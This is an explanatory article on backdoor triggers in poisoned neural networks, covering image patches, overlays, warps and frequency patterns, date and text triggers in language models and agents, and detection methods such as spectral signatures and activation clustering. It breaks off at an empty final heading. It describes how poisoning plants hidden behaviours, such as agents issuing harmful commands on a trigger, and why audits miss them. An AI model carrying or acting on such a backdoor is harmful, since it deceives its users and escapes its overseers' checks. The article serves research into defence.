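# Visual, textual and temporal triggers in poisoned models: how each type works and how it is detected

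## What a trigger is and how poisoning plants one

A trigger is a condition in a model's input that sets off a hidden behaviour someone planted in the model. The condition can be a small pattern in the corner of a photograph, a phrase in a request to a chatbot, or a date. Without it, the model works as its users expect. Researchers published the first attacks of this kind in 2017, against image classifiers. They have since demonstrated similar attacks on malware detectors, large language models and agents, which are language models that run commands and use other software on a person's behalf.

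A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. They start out random. A training program then adjusts them little by little until the model's outputs match a set of examples called the training data. An image classifier's examples are photographs labeled with what they show. A language model's are mostly text from the web, from which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A model's behavior therefore depends on its training data, and no developer of a large language model can read all of that data.

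Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data or weights so that the model acquires a behaviour its developer did not intend. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST (2025)) separates data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its weights. Some poisoning makes a model worse, which its developer can usually see in the ordinary performance figures. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model produce a target behaviour when the trigger is present, without changing those figures. In an image classifier the target behaviour is usually a wrong label, while in a language model it can be gibberish, a false statement or a harmful command. Microsoft, which has published a scanner for backdoored models, points out that a backdoor consists only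 of altered weights, unlike conventional malware, which is code that existing security tools search for.

### From training examples to a hidden rule

Take a classifier that names the animal in a photograph, and an attacker who wants every photograph with a small yellow square in the corner to come out as "cat". Write x for an ordinary photograph and y for its correct label. The trigger function T takes an input and returns the same input with the trigger added, so T(x) is the photograph with the square pasted in. Write t for the target output, here "cat". The attacker picks a small number of photographs, adds the square to each and labels them all "cat". The poisoned training set is then

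{clean pairs (x, y)} ∪ {poisoned pairs (T(x), t)}

The developer, who knows nothing of this, trains on the whole set in the usual way. Training searches for weights that make the loss small, the loss being a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the outputs in the training data. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) splits the loss into a clean part and a poisoned part. In simplified notation, for a model f with weights w:

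L(w) = Σ ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ ℓ(f(T(x)), t)

The first sum is over the clean pairs, the second is over the poisoned pairs, and ℓ is the penalty for a single wrong or uncertain answer. This is the ordinary training loss, and the attacker has changed only the set of training examples.

In clean-label poisoning, every training example keeps its correct label. The attacker might put the yellow square only on photographs of cats, so a person who checks the labels finds no mistake. According to NIST, this typically takes more poisoned examples than poisoning with wrong labels. Ordinary training text for language models needs no separate labels, because whatever follows the trigger in a poisoned document serves as the target output.

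Suppose the poisoned photographs show dogs, horses and owls. To reduce the second sum, the weights must produce "cat" for all of these pictures, and the square is the only thing they share. The square also predicts its label better than any natural feature does. Foxes also have pointed ears and otters also have whiskers, but every training photograph with the square is labelled "cat". No clean photograph contains the square, so a rule linking it to "cat" does not raise the first sum. Weights that encode the rule therefore give a lower total loss than weights that ignore it, and training moves towards lower loss.

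Networks tend to learn the simplest features that predict the answer, rather than memorising the poisoned photographs one by one. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) counts triggers among these simple features, alongside texture and colour. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, models usually learned the poisoned examples faster than the clean ones, which fits this account. Poisoned examples all push the weights towards the same answer, so their adjustments add up, while clean examples push towards many different answers and partly cancel out. BadNets, the original attack with a small visible patch, was an exception. Its loss on poisoned examples fell more slowly than on clean ones, though the models still learned the backdoor well in the end.

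The theoretical paper *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives the same result for a simplified network. When the trigger is unrelated to the features that matter for the real task, poisoning creates a trigger detector inside the network. The detector's influence on the output grows in proportion to the share of poisoned data and to the fourth power of the trigger's strength (how far the trigger shifts the input). Doubling the strength therefore multiplies the influence by sixteen. Clean accuracy changes only on the order of the square of the poisoned share, so in this model a backdoor can become strong well before it noticeably affects ordinary performance.

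The poisoned network learns a shortcut that overrides the rest of the input. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes this geometrically, with the trigger moving any input into a region of internal states that all lead to the target label. Other changes to the input can lead there too, so a model may respond to triggers that its attacker never chose. The planted rule "yellow square means cat" is also the same kind of rule as "whiskers mean cat". NIST reports that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Every detection method therefore has to assume something about what planted rules look like.

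### Measuring a backdoor, and why ordinary tests miss it

A poisoned model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and its attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the target behaviour. If the animal classifier correctly names 940 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, its clean accuracy is 94%. If an auditor then adds the yellow square to 200 photographs of animals other than cats and the classifier calls 190 of them "cat", its attack success rate is 95%. An untampered classifier might also have a clean accuracy of 94%, so that figure gives the auditor no reason for suspicion.

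A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean models, or clean inputs, that it wrongly flags. If a detector examines 50 clean classifiers and flags two, its false positive rate is 4%. A detection rate means little without a false positive rate. For example, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *Lazare, veni foras* that a detector flagged 91.4% of tampered models in their test, at a false positive rate of 9.7%.

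The auditor in the example knew about the yellow square. A real one does not, and has to hope that the trigger turns up among the test inputs by chance. Say it occurs in one of every million ordinary prompts, and the auditor tries 10,000 prompts drawn at random. The chance that at least one contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. For a 95% chance the auditor would need roughly three million prompts, and would still have to recognise the target behaviour on seeing it. One in a million is also generous to the auditor. A string of random characters may never occur in ordinary text at all, and then no number of ordinary prompts will find it.

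Standard benchmarks also fail to reveal the poisoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained poisoned and unpoisoned language models and compared them on a set of common tests. At the largest size, 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned model 58.3%. On a test set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models produced the target behaviour in 0.0% of samples.

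### How few documents are enough

Until 2025, studies of poisoned language models generally assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens, and larger models would require more. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

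The researchers trained language models from scratch at sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about twenty tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean data. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times with different random starts, which made 72 models. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and the target behaviour was gibberish. The researchers had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model, and it is high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised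 perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The runs with half and double the data are the most direct evidence that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, reports that the 600-million-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text they also trained on.

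Souly and colleagues found the same dependence with other target behaviours. In one experiment, they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally, stayed high. In another experiment, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model, so that the model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate.

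The figure of 250 documents covers only one crude behaviour, producing gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic notes that earlier work had found backdoors in code and in safety behaviour harder to plant. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor in pretrained models, before any post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When they continued to train the language-switching model on only clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers the tighter constraint.

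A year later, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives post-training, and found that it can. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train each model as an agent. The target behaviour, issuing a specific harmful command, was harder than producing gibberish. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking piece of text in the user's own request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string placed in an unrelated task. These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so they can't be compared with single-attempt rates. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The small,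 near-constant number of documents that can plant a simple behaviour is evidently not enough for every behaviour.

It is less clear whether larger models retain poison better. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the success rate with the ordinary-looking trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They used poisoned posts in public discussions to shift which of two named entities a model preferred. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The results may differ because a general preference does not last in the same way as a fixed command tied to a trigger. Both sets of models are also small by the standards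 of 2026.

### Routes into a model

Poisoning training data requires the least access, since developers collect much of it from public websites that anyone can write on. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and more tightly controlled, but developers often buy them from outside contractors, and an attacker could work for one.

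An attacker can also poison a model and then publish it. Many organisations use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Zeng and colleagues point out that the downloaded copy is often a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version a third party has uploaded to a public site. They describe a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security altered an open model to state one falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest of these sites. The altered model did as well as the original on standard benchmarks. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) list poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to attack agents that write code.

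An adapter is a small, downloadable set of weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model when added to it. A user who attaches a poisoned adapter to a clean model gets a poisoned model, even though the original weights are unchanged. Zeng and colleagues showed that a person who can write to a model's stored weights can also plant a backdoor by editing them directly, without any poisoned examples.

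Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft had not seen attackers use direct editing. In the real poisoning incidents that NIST lists, users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, and spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter. Both systems kept learning from whatever people sent them, and NIST's account mentions no planted trigger. Most of what researchers know about triggers comes from models they poisoned themselves.

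### Image, text and date triggers

An image trigger may be a visible patch like the yellow square, an object such as a pair of sunglasses, or a change too faint for a person to notice. The simplest text trigger is an exact string, but a text trigger can also be a writing style, or it can be semantic, which means it is defined by what the text is about, such as a person, place or topic.

A date trigger differs from other triggers in its condition, which is met when the model reads or infers that a given date has passed. The trigger still usually arrives as text. Zeng and colleagues open their paper with an agent that behaves well until it reads the first day of 2027 in a computer's terminal output.

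With a date trigger, the attacker also does not have to be involved when the trigger appears. In NIST's taxonomy, a backdoor attack requires control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, because someone has to add the trigger. This is true of a string of odd characters, which an attacker might hide on a web page for an agent to read, but not of a date. Nor is it true of the ordinary-looking trigger used by Hu and colleagues, a company's name in a file path, because users with such a path on their own computers would supply the trigger themselves.

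Adversarial examples and prompt injection are attacks that resemble triggers. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err. It works on models nobody has tampered with, whereas a trigger works because of an earlier change to the model. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a language model reads, whereas a trigger can be a harmless phrase that contains no instruction.

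### What a defender can inspect

A developer who trained a model has its training data and can search that data for poisoned examples before or after training. NIST notes that this works better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of the data, and 250 documents among 260 billion tokens is a very small share. The search also doesn't help if the attacker edited the weights instead, because the data then contains no poisoned examples.

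Someone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights but rarely its training data. They can examine the model's internal activity, try to reconstruct a trigger by searching for input changes that produce a suspect output, or run a scanner such as Microsoft's. An unmodified copy of the original model helps a great deal. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind the weight-editing result, said in a Microsoft Research blog post quoted by Pogorelec that reliably detecting such edits requires comparing the model's weights with the unmodified ones.

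A customer who uses a model only through a company's online service can see only its inputs and outputs, so Microsoft's scanner cannot examine it. The customer can still test the model, filter its inputs and monitor its outputs. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider monitoring outputs the more practical defence because, whatever the trigger was, the agent must still issue a command, and software or a person can check that command before it runs.

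## Image triggers, from visible patches to imperceptible pixel patterns

A model receives a colour image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for its red, green and blue light. An image trigger is a change to some of these numbers. Between 2017 and 2021 researchers published five main designs: a fixed patch, a faint overlay, a slight warp, a hidden pattern that differs from image to image, and a pattern in the image's frequencies. They tried to make the later designs harder to see. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly applies the same ideas to new targets, such as phone apps and models that answer questions about pictures, and to physical objects that work as triggers without mislabelled training images.

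### Patches

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the digit images are otherwise always dark. They poisoned a separate network for each of the 90 ways to have one digit misread as another. Each network misread more than 99.9% of triggered images as the target digit, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.17 percentage points.

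They then poisoned a traffic-sign detector so that it would read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. The sticker was about the size of a Post-it note and showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. With the yellow square, the attack success rate was 90.3%, and average clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned detector. An unpoisoned detector still recognised 81.3% of stop signs that carried the square, so covering part of the sign does not explain the result. The other two stickers worked slightly more often, but poisoning with the bomb cut accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful tester might have noticed.

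A person can see the sticker immediately. Gu and colleagues found that some groups of the detector's neurons (units that each compute one number) became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons remained after the researchers retrained only the detector's final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained detector classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker.

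### Overlays

An overlay spreads the trigger across the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a second picture into photographs of faces, like a watermark. If x is a pixel value in the photograph and t is the value at the same place in the pattern, the new value is

x′ = (1 − a)x + a t

where a, a number between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pattern. With a = 0.02, a pixel value of 200 under a pattern value of 255 becomes 0.98 × 200 + 0.02 × 255 = 201.1, which an image file stores as 201. At this strength no value can change by more than 5.1 levels. With a = 0.2, the same pixel becomes 211.

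The researchers attacked a system that recognises 1,283 people. They blended a Hello Kitty cartoon into 115 training images at a = 0.02 and labelled all of them as one person. Accuracy on clean images was 97.26%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. The system then identified 83.00% of faces blended with the cartoon at a = 0.2 as the target person. At a = 0.1 the figure was 37.26%, though it rose to 92.96% with 577 poisoned images. A network can therefore learn from a very faint pattern and still need a stronger one to respond reliably. An attacker can keep the pattern faint in the training images, where a reviewer might look for it, and strengthen it when using it.

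Visibility also depends on the pattern. At a = 0.2 the cartoon is clearly visible, but Chen and colleagues found random noise hard to notice at the same strength.

### Why faint changes can decide the output

A classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the label with the highest. In the simplest kind of model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

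A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the model rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. Now raise each pixel value by 2 of its 255 levels where the weight is positive, and lower it by 2 where the weight is negative. Each change adds only about 0.00008 to the score, but together they add

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8

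Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so adding 11.8 to that label's score multiplies its odds over any other label by more than 100,000. A person comparing the two images would probably not see a difference.

Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.03, because its contributions mostly cancel out. A small patch can also add 11.8, but it has to change each value much more. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels covers 1,200 values, and each would have to change by about 251 levels, nearly the whole range from black to white. In this model, a trigger can be faint only if it covers a large area.

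The calculation is simplified, because a real network has many layers, weights of many sizes, and responses that are not proportional to its input. The same arithmetic helps explain adversarial examples, where the attacker has to fit the pattern to the weights of an already trained network. In poisoning, training adjusts the weights to respond to the attacker's pattern.

### Warps and image-specific patterns

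*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps images instead of adding a pattern to them. It shifts parts of each image by tiny distances, as if the image were printed on rubber and slightly stretched, so a round traffic sign comes out not quite round. The stretch is the same for every image.

A model trained on such images may learn the small traces that warping leaves in individual pixels instead of the warp itself. This happened with Nguyen and Tran's first models, even though they gave the target label for warped images. The researchers fixed this by adding images with other, random warps and correct labels, so that only the chosen warp predicted the target. On traffic signs, the resulting model had a clean accuracy of 98.97% and an attack success rate of 98.78%.

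The researchers explained the attack to 40 participants and asked them to judge 50 traffic-sign images, half of them warped. The participants were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest error rate for patches, overlays and two other older designs was 7.7%. Warping is evidently much harder to spot, but the word "imperceptible" in the paper's title is too strong, since participants still caught about six in ten of the warped images.

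All the designs so far make the same change to every image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, instead trained a second network to hide a short string of text in an image, a technique called steganography. This network spreads the string over the picture as noise that depends on the picture, but the string stays the same, and the classifier learns to respond to it. On photographs from 200 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection, the attack success rate was 99.5%. Clean accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% without poisoning.

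The researchers also added the noise made for one photograph to another. On ImageNet, the success rate dropped to 23.3%, so the noise worked mainly on its own image. On a collection of celebrity faces it stayed at 98.1%, which suggests that the classifier had learned a feature the noise patterns share. This matters because many detectors search for a single pattern that works on every image. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) applied this kind of hidden, image-specific trigger to models used in phone apps.

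### Patterns in an image's frequencies

Any image can also be described as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves represent broad, gradual changes, such as a sky growing lighter towards the horizon, and high-frequency waves represent fine details, such as edges and texture. Zeng, Park and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) that low frequencies dominate natural photographs because colours mostly change gradually.

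Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, changed one medium and one high frequency by a fixed amount, which adds a faint ripple across the whole picture. They changed only the image's colour, not its brightness, because people are less sensitive to small differences in colour. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded 99.25% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 96.63%, compared with 97.20% without poisoning.

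A trigger that people cannot see may still stand out in a chart of the image's frequencies. Zeng, Park and colleagues found that patches, overlays and even near-invisible noise add unusual amounts of high-frequency content, which a detector can look for. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) reports that the ripple Wang and colleagues used is also visible in such a chart.

### Comparing visibility

A common measure of visibility is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, given in decibels (dB):

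PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average of the squared changes in pixel values, so a higher PSNR means that the altered image is closer to the original. Changing every pixel value by 2 levels gives a PSNR of 42.1 dB. The table lists the results each group of researchers reported for its own design. The datasets and models differ, so the results can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Design | Source and task | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Visibility |
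|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Gu and colleagues, traffic signs | 90.3% | 89.3% | Sticker in plain view |
| Overlay | Chen and colleagues, faces | 83.00% | 97.26% | a = 0.02 in training, 0.2 in use |
| Warp | Nguyen and Tran, traffic signs | 98.78% | 98.97% | 28% wrong answers from 40 people |
| Image-specific noise | Li and colleagues, ImageNet | 99.5% | 85.5% | 27.2 dB |
| Frequency ripple | Wang and colleagues, traffic signs | 99.25% | 96.63% | 40.9 dB |

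PSNR does not always match what people see. Li and colleagues compared their noise, at 27.2 dB, with a nearly transparent white square in the corner of the image, at 45.8 dB. The higher score implies that the square is much better hidden, but they found it quite obvious, especially against dark backgrounds, and thought their own images looked natural. PSNR averages over the whole image, and the square covered less than 1% of it, so even a solid white square of the same size scored 25.6 dB, only slightly worse than the noise. Tests with people, like the one by Nguyen and Tran, are better evidence of what a reviewer would miss.

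### Clean-label poisoning

The attacks above put wrong labels on the poisoned training images, so a reviewer who finds a dog labelled "cat" can remove it without knowing anything about triggers. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only images of the target class, so their labels are correct. The reviewer would have to notice the trigger itself, which is difficult if it is faint.

Correct labels also make the attack harder, because the model depends less on the trigger. A cat with a yellow square in the corner still has a cat's ears and whiskers, so the square adds little to the prediction. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) credits Turner, Tsipras and Madry with a 2019 solution that first alters the pictures to make their natural features less useful to the model, then adds the trigger.

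Wang and colleagues also kept the labels correct when they tested their frequency ripple on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They reached an attack success rate of 97.69%, but needed a stronger ripple, which lowered PSNR from 40.9 to 36.0 dB and made the trigger slightly more visible. Clean accuracy was 84.90%, slightly below the 86.05% they got with wrong labels and the 87.12% without poisoning.

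The training images need not contain the trigger. Dao, Doan and Wong added faint noise to correctly labelled images of the target class. They calculated the noise so that a model trained on these images would end up much like one trained on mislabelled photographs showing the trigger. A reviewer would find neither a wrong label nor a trigger. However, the attacker has to know the victim model's architecture and needs photographs of the trigger to calculate the noise.

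### Objects as triggers

Dao and colleagues used physical objects as triggers, such as sunglasses and a tennis ball, so an attacker can activate the backdoor without editing an image. In one of their examples, an employee puts on a particular pair of sunglasses and a face recognition system identifies him as the chief executive.

In the earliest work, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their poisoned detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues ran a larger test, photographing five people from five angles in sunglasses and in reading glasses. They tested the trigger on each person in turn, using the photographs of the other four as part of the poisoned data. The poisoned data had to include real photographs because adding glasses to faces digitally was not enough. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses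 worked in every photograph of two of the five people. For the other three, they failed in some photographs even with 200 poisoned images. Reading glasses, which cover less of the face, worked less well.

In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe similar findings from later studies. Sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts can be highly effective triggers, but the results depend on placement, viewpoint and image quality. Stickers can also make an object detector miss an object. A digital patch has the same pixel values every time, whereas a physical object varies in apparent size, shape, position and lighting. Dao and colleagues argue that memorising a fixed pattern is therefore not enough, and the model has to learn to recognise the object under varied conditions.

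### Compression, resizing and cameras

A faint digital pattern may be lost before the image reaches the model. JPEG compression breaks an image into frequencies and rounds the strength of each to a multiple of some step, usually with larger steps for high frequencies. If the step is 20, a ripple of strength 8 rounds to 0 and disappears, while one of strength 38 becomes 40. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, so a pattern that raises one pixel by 2 and lowers the next by 2 can vanish. A camera adds blur, noise and uneven light, and usually compresses the result.

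Attackers therefore have to balance how well a trigger is hidden against how durable it is. Wang and colleagues combined a high frequency, which is harder to see, with a medium one, which is more likely to survive filters that remove fine detail. In a small test, Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the attack still succeeded on 96%. This is probably because a warp moves whole outlines, which a camera preserves better than fine noise.

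### Models that take images and text

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer. An image encoder first turns the picture into lists of numbers. A smaller network called a projector converts these into the form that a language model uses for words, and the language model then writes the answer one token at a time. For an image I and a prompt q, the probability of an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T is

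p(y₁, …, y_T | I, q) = p(y₁ | I, q) × p(y₂ | y₁, I, q) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_{T−1}, I, q)

Each token the model generates depends on the image, so a trigger in the image can raise the probability of the attacker's chosen words at any point. Once the model has written the first of these words, the rest become more likely, because each token also depends on the earlier ones. According to *Phantasia* (2026), the planted words can make up the whole answer or appear anywhere within it.

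In an example from *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), a poisoned model writes "I have successfully attacked this model, lol" and then describes a man in a white shirt and black pants. When the model answers questions about a triggered picture, it attends to both the relevant parts and the trigger in the upper left corner. The trigger adds to the normal processing of the image without replacing it, so the rest of the answer stays sensible.

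*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compared five target behaviours: refusing to answer, adding the attacker's text to a normal answer, complying with a harmful request, calling one thing by another's name, and describing a different image. The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on data of which about 1% was poisoned. A small patch never made LLaVA-1.5 refuse, while an overlay did so 97.3% of the time. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were 5.2% with the patch and 64.3% with the overlay. When the researchers raised the poisoned share to 5%, the patch worked on LLaVA-1.5 99.3% of the time. They suggest that overlays are easier to learn because the model can respond after detecting only part of the pattern.

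Text triggers in the prompt were more reliable than either. At the 1% level, every text trigger the researchers tried made both models refuse at least 99.9% of the time. When they trained the models on a patch and a text trigger together, the models nearly always refused when shown only the text and never when shown only the patch.

*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) used a frequency trigger that leaves the prompt unchanged. Each wave in an image has a strength and a position. The trigger mixed in some of the strengths from another picture and kept the original positions, which largely determine the layout. It was meant to make the model insert planted text into an otherwise normal caption or answer. On one collection of photographs, the attack success rate was between 98.4% and 99.8% for three models. On a more varied collection, it was 89.3%, 83.6% and 54.5%. The rest of the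 answer changed little in quality. With the planted text removed, one model scored 0.560 on a question-answering test, compared with 0.561 for images without the trigger.

This trigger was also sensitive to image processing. On the first collection, JPEG compression reduced the success rates to between 53% and 64%. After blurring, the rates were 61.5% and 75.9% for two models and 8.5% for the third. Fainter triggers worked less often. When only 5% of the selected frequencies' strength came from the other picture, PSNR was about 33 dB and the attack succeeded 20% to 32% of the time. At 25%, success rose to between 55% and 99%, but PSNR fell to 24 dB, slightly below that of the solid white square in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

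*BackdoorVLM* had reached a different conclusion about frequency triggers. A pattern of regular stripes mostly failed in its tests, and the paper took this as a sign that the models resist such triggers. But Prodhan and colleagues poisoned 40% of the training data and controlled the training itself, while *BackdoorVLM* put the stripes in about 1% of the data and used ordinary training. Such differences are common in this field. Of the 16 papers covered by *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026), 14 used their own datasets, and even the definition of attack success rate varied. An attacker who can only slip a few images into another developer's training data is closer to the 1% case, in which the overlay often worked and the small patch mostly did not.

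## Detecting image triggers

Some detection methods need the training images, others the model's weights, and others only its inputs and outputs. Each method assumes something about the trigger, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption.

The best-known detection methods date from 2018 and 2019, when most attacks used a small visible patch, and their original scores are close to perfect. A 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues concludes that many of these methods still work on a patch that looks the same in every image. The methods struggle with triggers that vary between images and with backdoors planted by editing weights, and those built for patches can fail badly on overlays, warps and frequency patterns. The survey compares the methods qualitatively, without new measurements, so the failure rates below come from separate experiments on different data.

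### Spectral signatures

Suppose a training set contains 5,000 photographs of cats and 500 of other animals with a yellow square added, all labelled "cat". A small square changes a photograph far less than two photographs of cats differ from each other, so the 500 poisoned images do not stand out in their pixel values. Each layer of a network turns the image into a new list of numbers, called activations or a representation. Training strengthens whatever best predicts the label, in this case the square. In the later layers, the activations of the poisoned images therefore share a large component that those of the real cats lack.

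Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this difference to find poisoned images. The defender trains a network on the whole suspect dataset, then takes these steps for each label:

1. Record the representation R(x) of every training image x with that label, using one of the later layers.
2. Subtract the average representation R̄ from each.
3. Find the direction v along which the results vary most.
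4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which is its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores.

The defender then trains a new network on the remaining images. The defender guesses an upper limit on how many images per class could be poisoned, and the method removes one and a half times that many from every class, including classes with no poisoned images.

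For example, suppose 10 of 100 images are poisoned, and the real cats all lie at 0 along v while the poisoned images lie at 10. The average is then 1, so a real cat scores (0 − 1)² = 1 and a poisoned image scores (10 − 1)² = 81.

Tran and his co-authors proved that the method separates the two groups almost completely if

d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here d is the distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group, and ε is the poisoned share. If 10% of the images are poisoned, d must be at least 7.7σ. At 1% it must be at least 24.5σ, because a smaller group has less influence on the direction of greatest variation. The method can also work when this condition fails, but success is not guaranteed.

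The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one attack, they added a single grey pixel to pictures of planes and labelled them "bird". With 500 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 89.8%. The method removed all but seven of them, and retraining lowered the rate to 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. With 250 poisoned images, the method missed 57, its worst result in the main experiments, but retraining still cut the success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. It removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs. When the researchers applied the same steps to raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

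### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also train a network on the suspect data and examine one label at a time. They record the activations of the last hidden layer (the one just before the output), compress them to ten numbers per image, and use a standard clustering algorithm to split the images into two groups. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, this method put 99.97% of the images in the correct group, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw pixels.

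The algorithm always splits a class into two groups, even when the class is clean, so the defender must then decide whether either group is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new network without one of the groups and have it label the images left out. The new network labels most real cats as cats, but it labels a dog with a yellow square as a dog because it never learned to associate the square with cats. The researchers divided the number of images that received their original label by the number that received the most common other label, and treated a result below 1 as a sign of poisoning. Poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.54.

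This test is slow because it requires retraining. A quicker one compares the sizes of the two groups. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the groups usually split 15 to 85, whereas clean classes split between 50 to 50 and 30 to 70. But a class of warning signs that was 30% poisoned split 29 to 71, much like a clean class. Another quick test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. The score was usually higher for poisoned classes, but for the warning signs it was 0.09 with and without poisoning.

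### Poisoned images that blend in

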